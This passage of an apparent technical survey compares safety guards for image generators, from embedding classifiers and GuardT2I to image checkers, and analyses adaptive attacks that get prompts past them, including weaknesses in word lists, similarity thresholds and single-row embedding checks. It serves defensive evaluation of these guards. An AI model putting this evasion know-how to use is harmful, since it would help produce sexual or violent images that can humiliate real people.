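| New concepts, named openly | 89.5% | 74.6% | 86.7% |
| New concepts, as synonyms | 48.2% | 75.7% | 82.4% |
| New concepts, adversarial | 49.4% | 86.2% | 81.9% |

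Accuracy barely drops on 145 concepts that were not in the layer's training data, so an operator can add a concept without retraining. The adversarial results are less impressive than they look because the attack searched for text with nearly the same embedding as the explicit original, which favours any guard that reads embeddings. Even so, the language model did better than the layer on these prompts.

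The list also has to be long. Using a random half of it cut accuracy from 79.4% to 60.0% on the Unsafe Diffusion collection, and from 70.1% to 62.9% on I2P mixed with COCO captions. An operator therefore can't rely on related concepts to cover one that is missing from the list. The full-list figures are somewhat inflated, because the threshold was tuned separately on each collection.

### AEIOU and the signals inside the encoder

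CLIP's encoder has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each head gathers information from the tokens in its own way, and the layer then merges the results. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this merging obscures the evidence of harm, so a checker should not look for it in the final embedding. In the paper's plots of individual heads, one head separated violent and hateful prompts, but not sexual ones, from harmless prompts. Another worked well for sexual and hateful prompts but not for violent ones.

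Their guard therefore takes the output of every head at the closing marker, before the layer merges them. For each head it finds the direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts, using a standard method called linear discriminant analysis:

u = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average outputs for harmful and harmless prompts, and S measures how much the outputs vary within each group. Suppose the averages differ by 2 on each of two coordinates, but the spread is 1 on the first and 4 on the second. Then u is (2, 0.5), so the first coordinate, where the difference is more reliable, counts four times as much. The score for a new prompt is the length of its projection onto u, averaged over all heads, and the guard blocks prompts that score above a threshold. Because the method is simple, a check takes only 0.64 milliseconds with the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion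 1.4.

Wang and colleagues collected over 35,000 prompts, trained AEIOU on 2,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It flagged 98.3% of harmful prompts and 0.85% of harmless ones. A version trained without adversarial prompts flagged at least 98% of each of five adversarial sets. In the same test, Latent Guard flagged 50.2% of harmful prompts, 14.0% of harmless ones and 24.3% of SneakyPrompt's attacks. The comparison favours AEIOU, because it was trained on a sample from the same collections and Latent Guard presumably was not. Still, it suggests that Latent Guard's results on its own data don't carry over well to other prompts.

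It is less clear whether AEIOU's accuracy comes from reading individual heads. When Wang and colleagues used one layer at a time, CLIP's middle layers did better than its last ones, which fits their argument. Applying the same linear method to the final embedding would test this more directly.

### Harmful prompts or just different prompts

The three papers disagree about how well the final embedding separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qi and colleagues found clean clusters, Wang and colleagues found considerable overlap, and *Latent Guard*'s plot of plain CLIP embeddings shows the two kinds thoroughly mixed. All three rely partly on two-dimensional plots, which can hide a separation that exists in the full 768 dimensions, but the choice of harmless prompts probably matters more.

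*Latent Guard*'s harmless prompts are edited copies of harmful ones, so each pair differs in little except the concept. Removing the harmless copies from training cut the AUROC on synonyms from 0.914 to 0.607. Qi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used photo captions as harmless prompts. People write image prompts differently from captions. One of SafeGuider's sample attacks, for instance, credits an artist and an art website. A classifier trained with captions as its harmless prompts could therefore do well partly by recognising captions.

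Some of the results look suspicious in this light. SafeGuider's recogniser flagged 94.5% of the sexual prompts in I2P and 98.6% of the others, and AEIOU flagged 96.5% of the milder ones, even though human annotators have judged many I2P prompts harmless. After training on only five harmless and five harmful prompts, AEIOU flagged 91.7% of harmful prompts and 2.8% of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues count needing so little data as a strength, but the same result would occur if the harmful and harmless prompts differed in some obvious way unrelated to harm.

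The guards probably don't rely on style alone. SafeGuider's harmless captions include some with sensitive words in innocent uses, such as "nude" for the colour of a dress, so its recogniser can't just look for those words. But Wang and colleagues removed all captions with sensitive words from their harmless set, which makes their false positive rate harder to trust. A test on harmless prompts that people had typed into an image generator, like those in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, would show how much of the guards' accuracy depends on style. Until someone runs that test, I2P results and false positive rates from captions are weak evidence for either guard.

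### Attackers who know the guard

Qi and colleagues also tested SafeGuider against attackers with full knowledge of both the generator and the recogniser. They counted an attack as successful if the prompt got past the recogniser and an automatic detector found nudity in the image. Adapting the attack raised its success rate on the P4D prompts from 0.46% to at most 1.84%. When attackers aimed only to evade the recogniser, 7.34% of the prompts got through, but only 13.33% of those produced a harmful image. Evading the recogniser conflicts with producing a harmful image, because the recogniser detects much of what makes a prompt produce one.

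This is encouraging, but the test was small. Rates of 0.46% and 7.34% match 1 and 16 prompts out of 218, so the best attack probably succeeded with about four prompts. P4D is also a symbol injection set, and the recogniser is weaker on substitution. An adaptive attack that started from readable prompts would be a harder test.

The recogniser also has a structural weakness because it reads only one row of a table, while the generator uses all 77. Qi and colleagues confirmed that editing that row directly gets a harmful embedding past the guard. They argue that no typed prompt would produce the edited table. If they are right, only someone who controls the generator's internals could exploit the weakness.

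AEIOU did worse against a well-informed attacker. Wang and colleagues started from 100 openly sexual or bloody prompts and had three people judge the images. SneakyPrompt, which could only query the system, succeeded 46% of the time against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a simple word check, and never with AEIOU. A version of MMA-Diffusion that took AEIOU into account succeeded 28% of the time, down from 75% without the guard. After Wang and colleagues retrained the guard with 25 of the successful prompts, heavily weighted, the rate fell to 6%. Combining the original guard with the erasure method ESD reduced the rate to zero.

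Both papers adapted MMA-Diffusion, but they tuned it differently and started from different prompts. Part of the gap between 1.84% and 28% may therefore come from one attack being stronger than the other, so the gap doesn't show that SafeGuider is the more robust guard.

### Dependence on the encoder

A guard of this kind must be refitted for each new encoder, because the numbers one encoder produces have no meaning in another. FLUX.1 has two encoders. One is the same CLIP model as in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so Qi and colleagues could reuse their recogniser there. The other, T5, produces 4,096 numbers per token, which they reduced to 1,024 before training a new recogniser. The resulting guard missed 6.44% of the sexual I2P prompts and 0.41% of the sexual Ring-A-Bell prompts, close to the results on the older model. AEIOU also worked with T5 after refitting, flagging 97.3% of harmful prompts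 and 1.0% of harmless ones.

For generators that use other encoders, Qi and colleagues suggest the shortcut of running a separate copy of CLIP just for the guard. This would work technically, but the guard would no longer check the encoding that the generator uses, which was the original reason for reading the embedding. An attacker could exploit the difference between the two encodings.

Adversarial prompts depend on the encoder as well. In *InGuard*, Zeyu Wang, Xiaodan Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) ran the old attack sets on five recent generators. MMA-Diffusion's prompts, which were tuned on earlier models, produced pornographic images between 1.2% and 25.5% of the time. Ring-A-Bell's prompts did so 45% to 60% of the time. High catch rates on MMA-Diffusion therefore matter little for these generators, because many of its prompts fail even without a guard.

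The recent generators in this test use language models with billions of parameters as text encoders, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen. *InGuard* reads their embeddings with a small classifier trained separately for each generator. It averages the vectors of all tokens in the prompt rather than picking one. It then grades sexual content and gore by severity and checks for five protected cartoon characters. The paper compares this with two ordinary text classifiers, mBERT and mE5.

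| Checker | Accuracy, sexual content | Accuracy, gore | Accuracy, characters | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 89.2% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 13.1% |
| mE5 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 8.0% |
| Embedding classifiers, five generators | 93.0–93.8% | 95.2–95.8% | 98.2–98.8% | 3.8–6.6% |

The embedding classifiers win every comparison, but by modest margins, and possibly only because their encoders are far larger than mBERT or mE5. A separate language model of the same size might do equally well on the text. The embedding classifiers still have a practical advantage, because the generator already runs the large encoder and the classifier adds only 6 to 16 million parameters.

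*InGuard*'s false positive rates are higher than SafeGuider's or AEIOU's, and probably more realistic. A vision-language model wrote most of both the harmful and the harmless prompts by describing real pictures, and some of the harmless ones are deliberately borderline.

*InGuard* leaves robustness to adversarial rewriting for future work, and SafeGuider's adaptive tests can't supply the missing evidence. One attack that failed against SafeGuider is modelled on a trick that works on language models. Qi and colleagues attribute its failure to CLIP processing all tokens in parallel, without the bias towards later tokens that they observe in language models. This explanation is doubtful, because CLIP's text encoder also lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the explanation is right, though, the same attack might succeed against a guard that reads a language model's embeddings.

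A checker can also read the generator's response to the embedding. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes CSTI, a detector that applies linear classifiers to summary statistics from the first steps of image generation. It needs no adversarial prompts for training, and it worked on five generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the recent Z-Image. It cut generation time by over 60% on the requests it stopped. It doesn't depend on the format of the encoder's output, but the operator has to fit a new detector for each generator and each kind of harm.

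## GuardT2I, which translates the encoding back into plain text

The guards in the previous section turn a prompt embedding into a score. GuardT2I, which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, instead uses a language model to write out the prompt that the embedding appears to encode. The guard then checks this reconstruction for forbidden words and compares it with what the user typed. The reconstruction should closely match a harmless prompt, but for an adversarial prompt it should be closer to a description of the image the prompt would produce.

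### Reading an embedding with a language model

The language model in GuardT2I is a decoder, which writes text one token at a time and predicts each token from the ones before it. An ordinary decoder has only its own text to go on. To let it use the prompt embedding as well, Yang and colleagues added a cross-attention layer to each of its 24 blocks. *Latent Guard* uses the same kind of layer to compare a prompt with a concept. In GuardT2I, the layer computes:

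softmax(eKᵀ / √d) · V

Here e is the prompt embedding. K and V, the keys and values, are two sets of vectors that presumably come from the text written so far. As in *Latent Guard*, the softmax gives weights that the layer uses to average the values. After the last block, a final layer converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

In a standard translation model, the new text supplies the queries and the source supplies the keys and values, so the model can look up the part of the source it needs for each new word. Yang and colleagues' formula reverses these roles, with the embedding e supplying the queries. Taken literally, it gives one output for each row of the embedding instead of one for each word of the new sentence, which doesn't fit the rest of the block. This may just be a notation error.

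The GuardT2I paper also represents e as a single vector, although Stable Diffusion's embedding has 77 rows, and doesn't specify how many of those rows the decoder reads. If the decoder reads only the closing marker's row, GuardT2I has the same structural weakness as SafeGuider.

### Training on ordinary captions

Yang and colleagues took 10 million captions at random from LAION-COCO, a collection of 600 million captions paired with web images. They ran each caption through Stable Diffusion's text encoder and stored the resulting embedding next to the caption. The decoder, which started from publicly available pre-trained weights, then learned to recover each caption from its embedding. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, added up over the tokens of the caption:

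L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₀, …, yₜ₋₁; e)

Here yₜ is the correct token at position t, y₀ is a start marker, and p is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct token. In one of the paper's examples, a white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat, the loss grows by 0.22 if the decoder gives "birthday" a probability of 0.8, and by 3.0 if it gives 0.05. The decoder can predict "bear" from "teddy" alone, but nothing in "a white teddy bear wearing a" points to a birthday, so it needs the embedding to predict that word well.

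The formula includes the correct earlier tokens because Yang and colleagues trained the decoder with teacher forcing, which means it always continued from the true caption, even where it would have written something else. In use there is no true caption, so the decoder continues from its own output, and an early mistake can lead to more. This may be why some reconstructions repeat phrases. For a harmless prompt about the view from a porch, the decoder wrote "of a house of a house with mountains with mountains with".

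Training GuardT2I took 50 passes over the data and about 768 hours on gaming graphics cards, or roughly a month on a single card. Like other guards that take the embedding as input, it needs retraining for each new text encoder. Its decoder has 434 million parameters, so retraining it is a much bigger job than retraining SafeGuider's three-layer network. Yang and colleagues tested GuardT2I on only one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

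The training data contains no adversarial prompts, and nobody had to label the captions as harmful or harmless. However, some captions must be explicit, because a decoder that had never seen sexual language would struggle to write the reconstructions that reveal an adversarial prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore chose an unfiltered collection.

### From reconstruction to verdict

GuardT2I makes its decision as follows:

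1. The text encoder produces the prompt embedding as usual, and the generator starts work on the picture.
2. The decoder writes a reconstruction from the embedding.
3. If the reconstruction contains any word on a list of 25 forbidden words, the guard stops the generator.
4. Otherwise, a separate model scores how similar the reconstruction is to the original prompt. If the score is below a threshold, the guard stops the generator.
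5. If the reconstruction passes both checks, the generator finishes the picture.

The model in step 4 is an off-the-shelf sentence transformer, which represents sentences with similar meanings as similar vectors. It can therefore recognise paraphrases.

One of the paper's harmless prompts is for "an image of a birthday gift certificate". The decoder turns the embedding into "an image of a gift certificate for a birthday". No word in the reconstruction is on the list and the similarity score is 0.98, so the prompt passes. The repetitive reconstruction of the porch prompt also passes, with a score of 0.90.

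One rejected prompt mixes ordinary words with meaningless fragments and contains no openly explicit word. The decoder turns its embedding into a short, readable sentence about a married couple having sex. That sentence contains a listed word, so the guard stops the generator at step 3. The prompt would also have failed step 4, because the similarity score is only 0.10.

### The claimed advantages

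Yang and colleagues claim that, unlike ordinary classifiers, the guard needs no harm labels, gives a readable reason for each decision, and lets the operator edit its word list at any time. They also say it adds no waiting time.

GuardT2I saves work on labelling. SafeGuider's training set included thousands of adversarial prompts, some from MMA-Diffusion, while GuardT2I was trained on none of the attacks it was later tested on. The operator still has to define harm, though, and the only explicit definition in GuardT2I is the word list.

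That list is short and covers very little. Although a diagram in the paper includes "blood" among the forbidden words, the list in the appendix contains only sexual terms. One of them appears twice, at least two are misspelt, and a few have innocent uses, such as "blow", which could appear in a prompt about a child with birthday candles. An operator could easily improve the list, but checking the reconstruction instead of the prompt helps with only one weakness of word lists, their failure to catch disguised wording.

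The readable reason is useful when the decoder produces a clear sentence, as with the married couple. It is less convincing for another of the paper's prompts, which asks for a woman in shorts sitting on a chair in the style of a named artist. The reconstruction describes the sitter as nude, and the similarity score is 0.37. Yang and colleagues treat reconstructions like this as revealing the attacker's actual intention, but the decoder only produces a likely caption for an embedding, which can lean towards nudity because of the artist's name or the pictures and captions that CLIP learned from. The user may have wanted exactly what they typed. A refusal could still be right if the generator would have drawn a nude, but an operator shouldn't use the reconstruction as evidence against the user.

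The measured times support the claim about speed. On a data-centre graphics card, the decoder took 0.033 seconds and the similarity model 0.026 seconds, or 0.059 seconds in total. Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 17.8 seconds per picture, or 0.36 seconds per step, so the guard could finish before the generator completed its first step. The decoder writes one token at a time, so longer prompts presumably take longer, but the guard would still finish well before even a generator that needed only one second per picture.

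Yang and colleagues say GuardT2I responds to an adversarial prompt about 300 times faster than Safety Checker. Nearly all of that difference arises because Safety Checker can only check a finished picture, so any fast prompt checker would have a similar advantage. GuardT2I's main drawback is the memory it needs. Its two models have a total of 538 million parameters, compared with 290 million for Safety Checker and about a billion for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

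### What each check contributes

In Yang and colleagues' own tests, GuardT2I had an average AUROC of 96.8%, compared with 91.5% for the best commercial service. But when Qi and colleagues later retested it, it refused 73% of one set of harmless captions and 48% of another. To measure how much each check contributes, Yang and colleagues ran the checks separately on four sets of adversarial prompts. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage.

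| Check | Average | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | I2P, sexual | I2P, all themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 59.65 | 53.30 | 80.20 | 53.25 | 51.85 |
| Similarity alone | 94.60 | 97.39 | 97.17 | 91.42 | 92.41 |
| Both | 95.58 | 97.86 | 98.86 | 93.05 | 92.56 |

The similarity check accounts for almost all of the performance, and adding the word list raises the average by only about one point. Like GPT-4o's one-word verdicts, the list gives no graded score, so we can roughly estimate from its AUROC how many attacks it catches on its own. If the list flagged no harmless prompts, it caught about 60% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, 7% of the SneakyPrompt prompts and 4% of the full I2P set.

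These estimates make the paper's examples look unrepresentative. The paper shows seven adversarial prompts with their reconstructions, and all seven trigger the word list, so each reconstruction contains an incriminating word. For most SneakyPrompt and I2P prompts, the reconstruction apparently contains no such word, and the operator would see only a low similarity score and a sentence that doesn't match the prompt.

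Yang and colleagues present GuardT2I as a translator that exposes hidden meaning. In the ablation, it often seems to do that on MMA-Diffusion's prompts, but on the other sets it mostly detects prompts that the decoder can't reproduce. A prompt may be hard to reproduce because it hides something, or just because it is written in a way that was rare in the decoder's training data.

This probably affects I2P. The decoder learned from captions, and the harmless prompts that Yang and colleagues show all read like captions, but many I2P prompts contain strings of artist names and rendering terms. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark of harmful prompts, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used perplexity to measure how predictable several prompt collections are to a language model. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. I2P had a perplexity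 of 2,587, compared with 86 for their own collection, which they had polished for clarity. They also found that only 32% of the images generated from I2P prompts were risky.

As with SafeGuider and AEIOU, a high score on I2P is therefore weak evidence that the guard can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The word list can't have helped much with I2P's violent, hateful or shocking prompts, since it has no words for those themes. Yet Yang and colleagues report an AUROC above 90% for all five themes they plot. Either the embeddings of these prompts carry harmful content that the prompts leave out, or the decoder reproduces this kind of writing badly. A test on harmless prompts with the same artist names and rendering terms would help to separate the two explanations.

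The opposite case, a violent scene described openly in a plain caption, may be more worrying. GuardT2I should be able to reconstruct the caption easily, so it would get a high similarity score, and the published word list contains no words that would catch it. Zhang and colleagues' polished prompts would be a good test of this weakness.

### The published failures

Yang and colleagues describe one failure of each kind in the main paper and add a second of each in the appendix.

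The missed prompt in the main paper openly asks for a news photo of an elderly Donald Trump in jail. The decoder reproduced the request quite accurately, giving a similarity score of 0.74, and the word list had no entry for fake news about politicians, so the guard let the prompt through.

The suggested remedy is to add "Donald Trump" to the list. This would block the fake photo, but also a newspaper cartoon or a picture of an inauguration. An operator could instead give the reconstruction to one of the text checkers described earlier, such as a language model with a written policy, which might be able to tell these requests apart. Yang and colleagues don't test that combination, though they suggest running GuardT2I in parallel with other moderation tools.

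The second missed prompt places Thanos, a villain from the Marvel films, in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. The paper counts it as adversarial because it comes from I2P, but it is hard to see what harm the picture would do, so GuardT2I was arguably right to let it through.

In the main paper's example of a false alarm, the prompt asked for an image containing the words "malayalam and kavithakali". The decoder wrote "kavali and kavali" instead, and the score fell to 0.69. In the appendix, the decoder scrambled the words of a prompt for the cover of a book on criminological theory, with "criminological" misspelt, and the score was 0.63. Yang and colleagues attribute these false alarms to rare terms, and argue that they do less harm because the generator would have had difficulty drawing such terms anyway.

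That argument is too generous to the guard. Malayalam has tens of millions of speakers, most of them in southern India, and a user who asks for a picture with Malayalam words would probably prefer a flawed picture to an accusation of misuse. People who write about less common languages, places and names would also get more of these false alarms, and perhaps so would people who make spelling mistakes.

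The four scores also show that adjusting the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. If one threshold applied to all four prompts, it must have been above 0.69, since the guard rejected the Malayalam prompt, and no higher than 0.74, since it accepted the Trump prompt. Raising the threshold enough to stop the Trump prompt would leave both false alarms in place, and lowering it enough to remove them would let even more prompts through. A threshold high enough to stop the Thanos prompt, which scored 0.92, would also reject the harmless view from the porch.

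### An attacker with conflicting aims

Yang and colleagues argue that GuardT2I is hard to evade even for an attacker who knows exactly how it works. To get a forbidden picture, the attacker needs an embedding with the forbidden meaning. If the decoder reads the embedding correctly, the reconstruction will contain that meaning. The prompt has to resemble the reconstruction to pass the similarity check, and the reconstruction has to avoid every word on the list. Moving the prompt away from the forbidden meaning makes it easier to get past the guard but makes the generator less likely to draw what the attacker wanted.

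This argument is good as long as the decoder is accurate and the list is complete. It is weaker for attacks that don't need to hide anything from the decoder. Yang and colleagues assume that an adversarial prompt has to look nonsensical, which is true of symbol injection but not of vocabulary substitution. A readable prompt that implies forbidden content could be decoded almost unchanged and pass both checks if neither the prompt nor its decoded version contains a listed word. GuardT2I did well on SneakyPrompt's prompts, but SneakyPrompt computed them without accounting for this guard.

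To test the argument, Yang and colleagues adapted MMA-Diffusion, an attack that three of them had helped to create. MMA-Diffusion adjusts a prompt step by step to reduce a loss, and the adapted version reduces a mixture of two:

L = (1 − α) · L(generator) + α · L(guard)

The first loss is low when the prompt steers the generator towards forbidden content, and the second is low when the guard gives the prompt a high similarity score. The weight α sets the balance between them, so an α of 0.2 mostly favours producing the forbidden image and an α of 0.8 mostly favours getting past the guard. Yang and colleagues ran the attack on 100 sexual prompts at six settings.

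| Weight on the guard (α) | Prompts that got past GuardT2I | Share of those that gave a harmful image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 36.00% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 25.50% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 25.50% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 25.81% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 18.75% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 12.67% | 9% |

At the best setting for the attacker, 62% of the prompts got past the guard and 25.81% of those produced a harmful image, so 16% succeeded overall. When Yang and colleagues doubled the number of steps, which took about 30 minutes of computing per prompt, the highest success rate was 24%.

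In the table, as α rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the bypass rate more than doubles, but the share of harmful images falls by almost two thirds. If the two had been independent, an attacker could have combined the highest bypass rate with the highest share of harmful images and succeeded about 26% of the time. The actual success rate never exceeded 16% in the standard test.

It is much less clear that these numbers show the most an attacker could achieve. The 24% comes from only 100 prompts, so the true rate even for this attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 33%. The table also reports each setting separately, whereas a real attacker could try all six on the same prompt and keep whichever worked. Depending on how much the successes overlap, that attacker would succeed with between 16 and 75 of the 100 prompts.

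The computing time isn't much of a deterrent either. At 30 minutes per attempt and a success rate of 24%, an attacker would need about two hours on a data-centre graphics card for each prompt that works. The attacker can then reuse or share that prompt until the operator changes the guard.

A stronger attack may also be possible. The attack's second loss covers only the similarity check, so the attack isn't optimised to keep listed words out of the reconstruction. The attack also relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to the prompt would change the loss. The decoder outputs a sequence of separate words, and gradients don't pass through a choice of words without some special technique. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. If the gradients were poor, the search was poorly guided, and part of the guard's apparent robustness would disappear against an attacker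 who used a different search method. Wang and colleagues point out that robustness against one family of attacks doesn't necessarily carry over to prompts produced by another mechanism.

### How the test counted success

Yang and colleagues relied on Stable Diffusion's built-in detector to judge the images, so they counted any harmful image it missed as a failed attack. At the setting with the highest success rate, 62 prompts got past GuardT2I, and 16 of those produced images that triggered the detector. The other 46 may have produced harmless images or harmful ones that the detector missed, and Yang and colleagues report no human check of them. In principle, the true success rate at that setting could be anything up to 62%.

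The detector's record on similar prompts is somewhat concerning. When Qi and colleagues ran MMA-Diffusion's prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the built-in detector did not flag 53.09% of them. Some of those prompts may have produced harmless pictures, so this figure isn't a miss rate. But if the detector had caught only half of the harmful images in the GuardT2I test, the 16% would become 32%.

Many operators of Stable Diffusion would also run this detector as their image checker, and it would block the images that Yang and colleagues counted as successful attacks. The test doesn't count the images most likely to reach a user, which are those that get past both GuardT2I and the detector.

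Attacks on GuardT2I had a 24% success rate, while Yang and colleagues cite 85.48% for Safety Checker. This difference doesn't show that GuardT2I is harder to defeat, because the two figures come from different kinds of attack. Yang and colleagues' conference poster lists the 85.48% under results for adversarial images, where the attacker manipulates a picture, but the attacks on GuardT2I changed only the prompt.

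Yang and colleagues also observe that the adaptive prompts that succeeded tended to produce poorer pictures, which they think weakens the threat. They support this with a few examples but no measurements. Poor quality would matter to someone who wanted polished pornography, but a crude picture can still humiliate the person it shows.

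## Checkers that inspect the finished image

An image checker classifies the finished picture, whereas GuardT2I tries to infer from the prompt's embedding what the generator will draw. The wording of the prompt therefore doesn't matter to an image checker, which can detect a nude equally well whether the prompt was a string of nonsense tokens or an open request. It also covers images that nobody intended, such as gore from an innocent prompt, and doesn't need retraining for each new text encoder.

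The main drawback of checking finished images is the computing time spent generating those that are then rejected. A checker that receives only the pixels also has to distinguish a medical illustration from pornography without any information about who requested it or why.

### Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker

Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022 included the Safety Checker, but no explanation of how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, pieced the method together from the code of version 1.4:

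1. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector, v.
2. The checker computes the cosine similarity between v and 17 stored vectors, c₁ to c₁₇. Each stored vector is CLIP's encoding of a short text that names a forbidden concept.
3. Each concept has its own threshold, t. The checker blocks the picture if cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any of the 17 concepts.

Because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, a picture of a naked person should land near the encoding of the word "nudity".

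The checker also compares the picture with three "special care" concepts. If the picture matches one, the checker lowers the thresholds for all 17 other concepts. For example, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20 would normally pass. If the picture also matches a special care concept and the threshold drops to 0.19, the checker blocks it.

The developers published the stored vectors but not the words behind them, and later explained that they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by encoding a long list of candidates and comparing them with the stored vectors. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and none covers violence or gore. The three special care concepts describe children, so the checker applies stricter thresholds to pictures of children,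 but these do not help it catch violent ones. A study that uses this checker as its judge, as Yang and colleagues did for GuardT2I, can therefore count only sexual images as successful attacks.

Another weakness of the design is that one vector has to summarise the whole picture, so an explicit part of a crowded scene may barely affect the vector. Rando and colleagues suggest cutting the picture into parts and checking each one.

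The checker also blocked some harmless pictures. When the team asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The checker had no rule about Trump, but CLIP happened to place pictures of him close to one of the forbidden concepts.

### Classifiers trained on labelled pictures

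Q16 and Multihead Detector also start from CLIP's encoding of the picture, but they learn what to flag from labelled examples. Q16 classifies a picture as inappropriate or not, while Multihead Detector has separate outputs for several kinds of harm. Both are small and take about 0.2 seconds or less per picture.

Their accuracy depends heavily on how closely new pictures resemble the training data. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, a safety benchmark for image generators, compared several checkers using the F1 score:

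F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are harmful) and recall (another name for the true positive rate), and is high only if both are high. Multihead Detector had an F1 of 0.94 on the generated pictures published with it, 0.50 on UnsafeBench, which mixes real and generated pictures, and 0.18 on SMID, a set of real photographs that people rated for moral content. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker scored between 0.26 and 0.36 on the same three sets.

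The drop from 0.94 to 0.18 has two possible causes, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. The pictures changed from generated images to photographs, and the definition of harm also changed, since SMID counts a picture as unsafe if people gave it a low moral rating.

### Commercial image services

Commercial services check images against fixed categories that often cover less than their text categories. Azure Content Moderator gives one score for sexually explicit pictures and another for suggestive ones. OpenAI's omni-moderation accepts text and images, but at its launch in 2024 it checked images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm.

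### Vision-language guards with a written policy

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and outputs text, so operators can give it a written policy, as they can with the language models that check prompts.

LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) has a default policy with nine categories, such as hate, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty. Each category has a list of what images should not show and a list of what they can show. The operator of a medical site can move an item about nudity from the first list to the second, or allow the whole category. The model outputs a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a written rationale.

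Getting a model to follow the policy took special training. Before it, the underlying model described pictures correctly but paid little attention to the rules. Helff and colleagues took pictures that people had labelled unsafe and rewrote the policy to allow that category, so the right answer became "safe". They call these cases policy exceptions. To measure the result, they combined the share of exceptions the guard gets right (PER) with its balanced accuracy (Acc), the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe pictures:

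PES = 2 · PER · Acc / (PER + Acc)

A guard with 90% accuracy that gets only 30% of the exceptions right would have a policy exception score of 0.45, well below their ordinary average of 0.60. The formula penalises a guard that detects harm but fails to apply the operator's rules.

LlavaGuard's rationales may not reflect how it reaches its verdicts. A model wrote the rationales in the training data after being given the correct rating and category, because rationales written without them were often incoherent. LlavaGuard may therefore have learned to write good justifications for a verdict it has already been given.

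ImageGuard, the checker that Li and colleagues built for their benchmark, covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property as well as sexual, violent and hateful content. Two people labelled each of the 68,000 pictures in its dataset, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. The team also added layers that help the model connect the words of the policy to parts of the picture, and a training loss that aligns pictures with captions. Training on the labelled pictures alone raised the overall F1 from 0.551 to 0.840, and the additions raised it only to 0.860.

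Google's ShieldGemma 2 (2025) has 4 billion parameters and scores images for sexual, violent and dangerous content. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and accepts text and images. Its predecessor, Llama Guard 3 Vision, was built to judge chatbot conversations, and Helff and colleagues found this insufficient for judging images on their own.

*SafeVision* (2025) raises a practical objection to this whole approach: the large general models are too slow and expensive to check every picture, and the small ones often do worse than ordinary classifiers. A newer small model suggests that the second part of the objection is becoming less serious. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer one yes-or-no question about a picture, such as whether it contains sexually explicit material. As in SafeGuider's recogniser,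 a softmax function turns the two raw outputs, here for "yes" and "no", into a score:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 1, the score is about 0.73, above the default threshold of 0.5, so the model flags the picture. The operator can adjust this threshold, which isn't possible with a one-word verdict from GPT-4o. Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 83.8% on three image benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for the next best model, although LlavaGuard did better on its own benchmark.

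However, checking content against a long policy requires many questions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied Shieldstral to a ten-label policy for the social network Bluesky, which took ten model calls per post. A post counted as safe only if all ten scores were below 0.5.

Training data is another limit. Shieldstral was trained on 45.2 million text samples from public sources but only about 4.5 million samples with images. A language model can rewrite a harmless sentence into a harmful one, but Calvi and colleagues had no equally easy way to alter pictures. They reworded the questions instead and added ordinary photographs as safe examples.

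*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) uses a different training order for its guard, SafeGuard-VL. The guard first learns what unsafe pictures contain and then learns to apply policies, which is meant to preserve the model's general abilities. In the paper's example, under a policy that allows sexual content, the guard lets one picture through but still blocks the others.

### A test on generated pictures

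Jin and colleagues compared image checkers on pictures from ten generators. For the harmless set, they generated 10,000 pictures from 1,000 harmless DiffusionDB prompts and kept 6,000 after people had labelled them. For the harmful set, they sampled 1,000 prompts from their own collection, generated another 10,000 pictures and kept 5,439.

| Checker | Harmful pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged | AUROC | Time per picture |
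|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 0.918 | Not reported |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% | 0.877 | 0.21 s |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% | 0.870 | 0.20 s |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 0.704 | 12.6 s |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 0.769 | 0.14 s |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.12% | 0.699 | Not reported |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.0% | 0.30% | 0.504 | Not reported |

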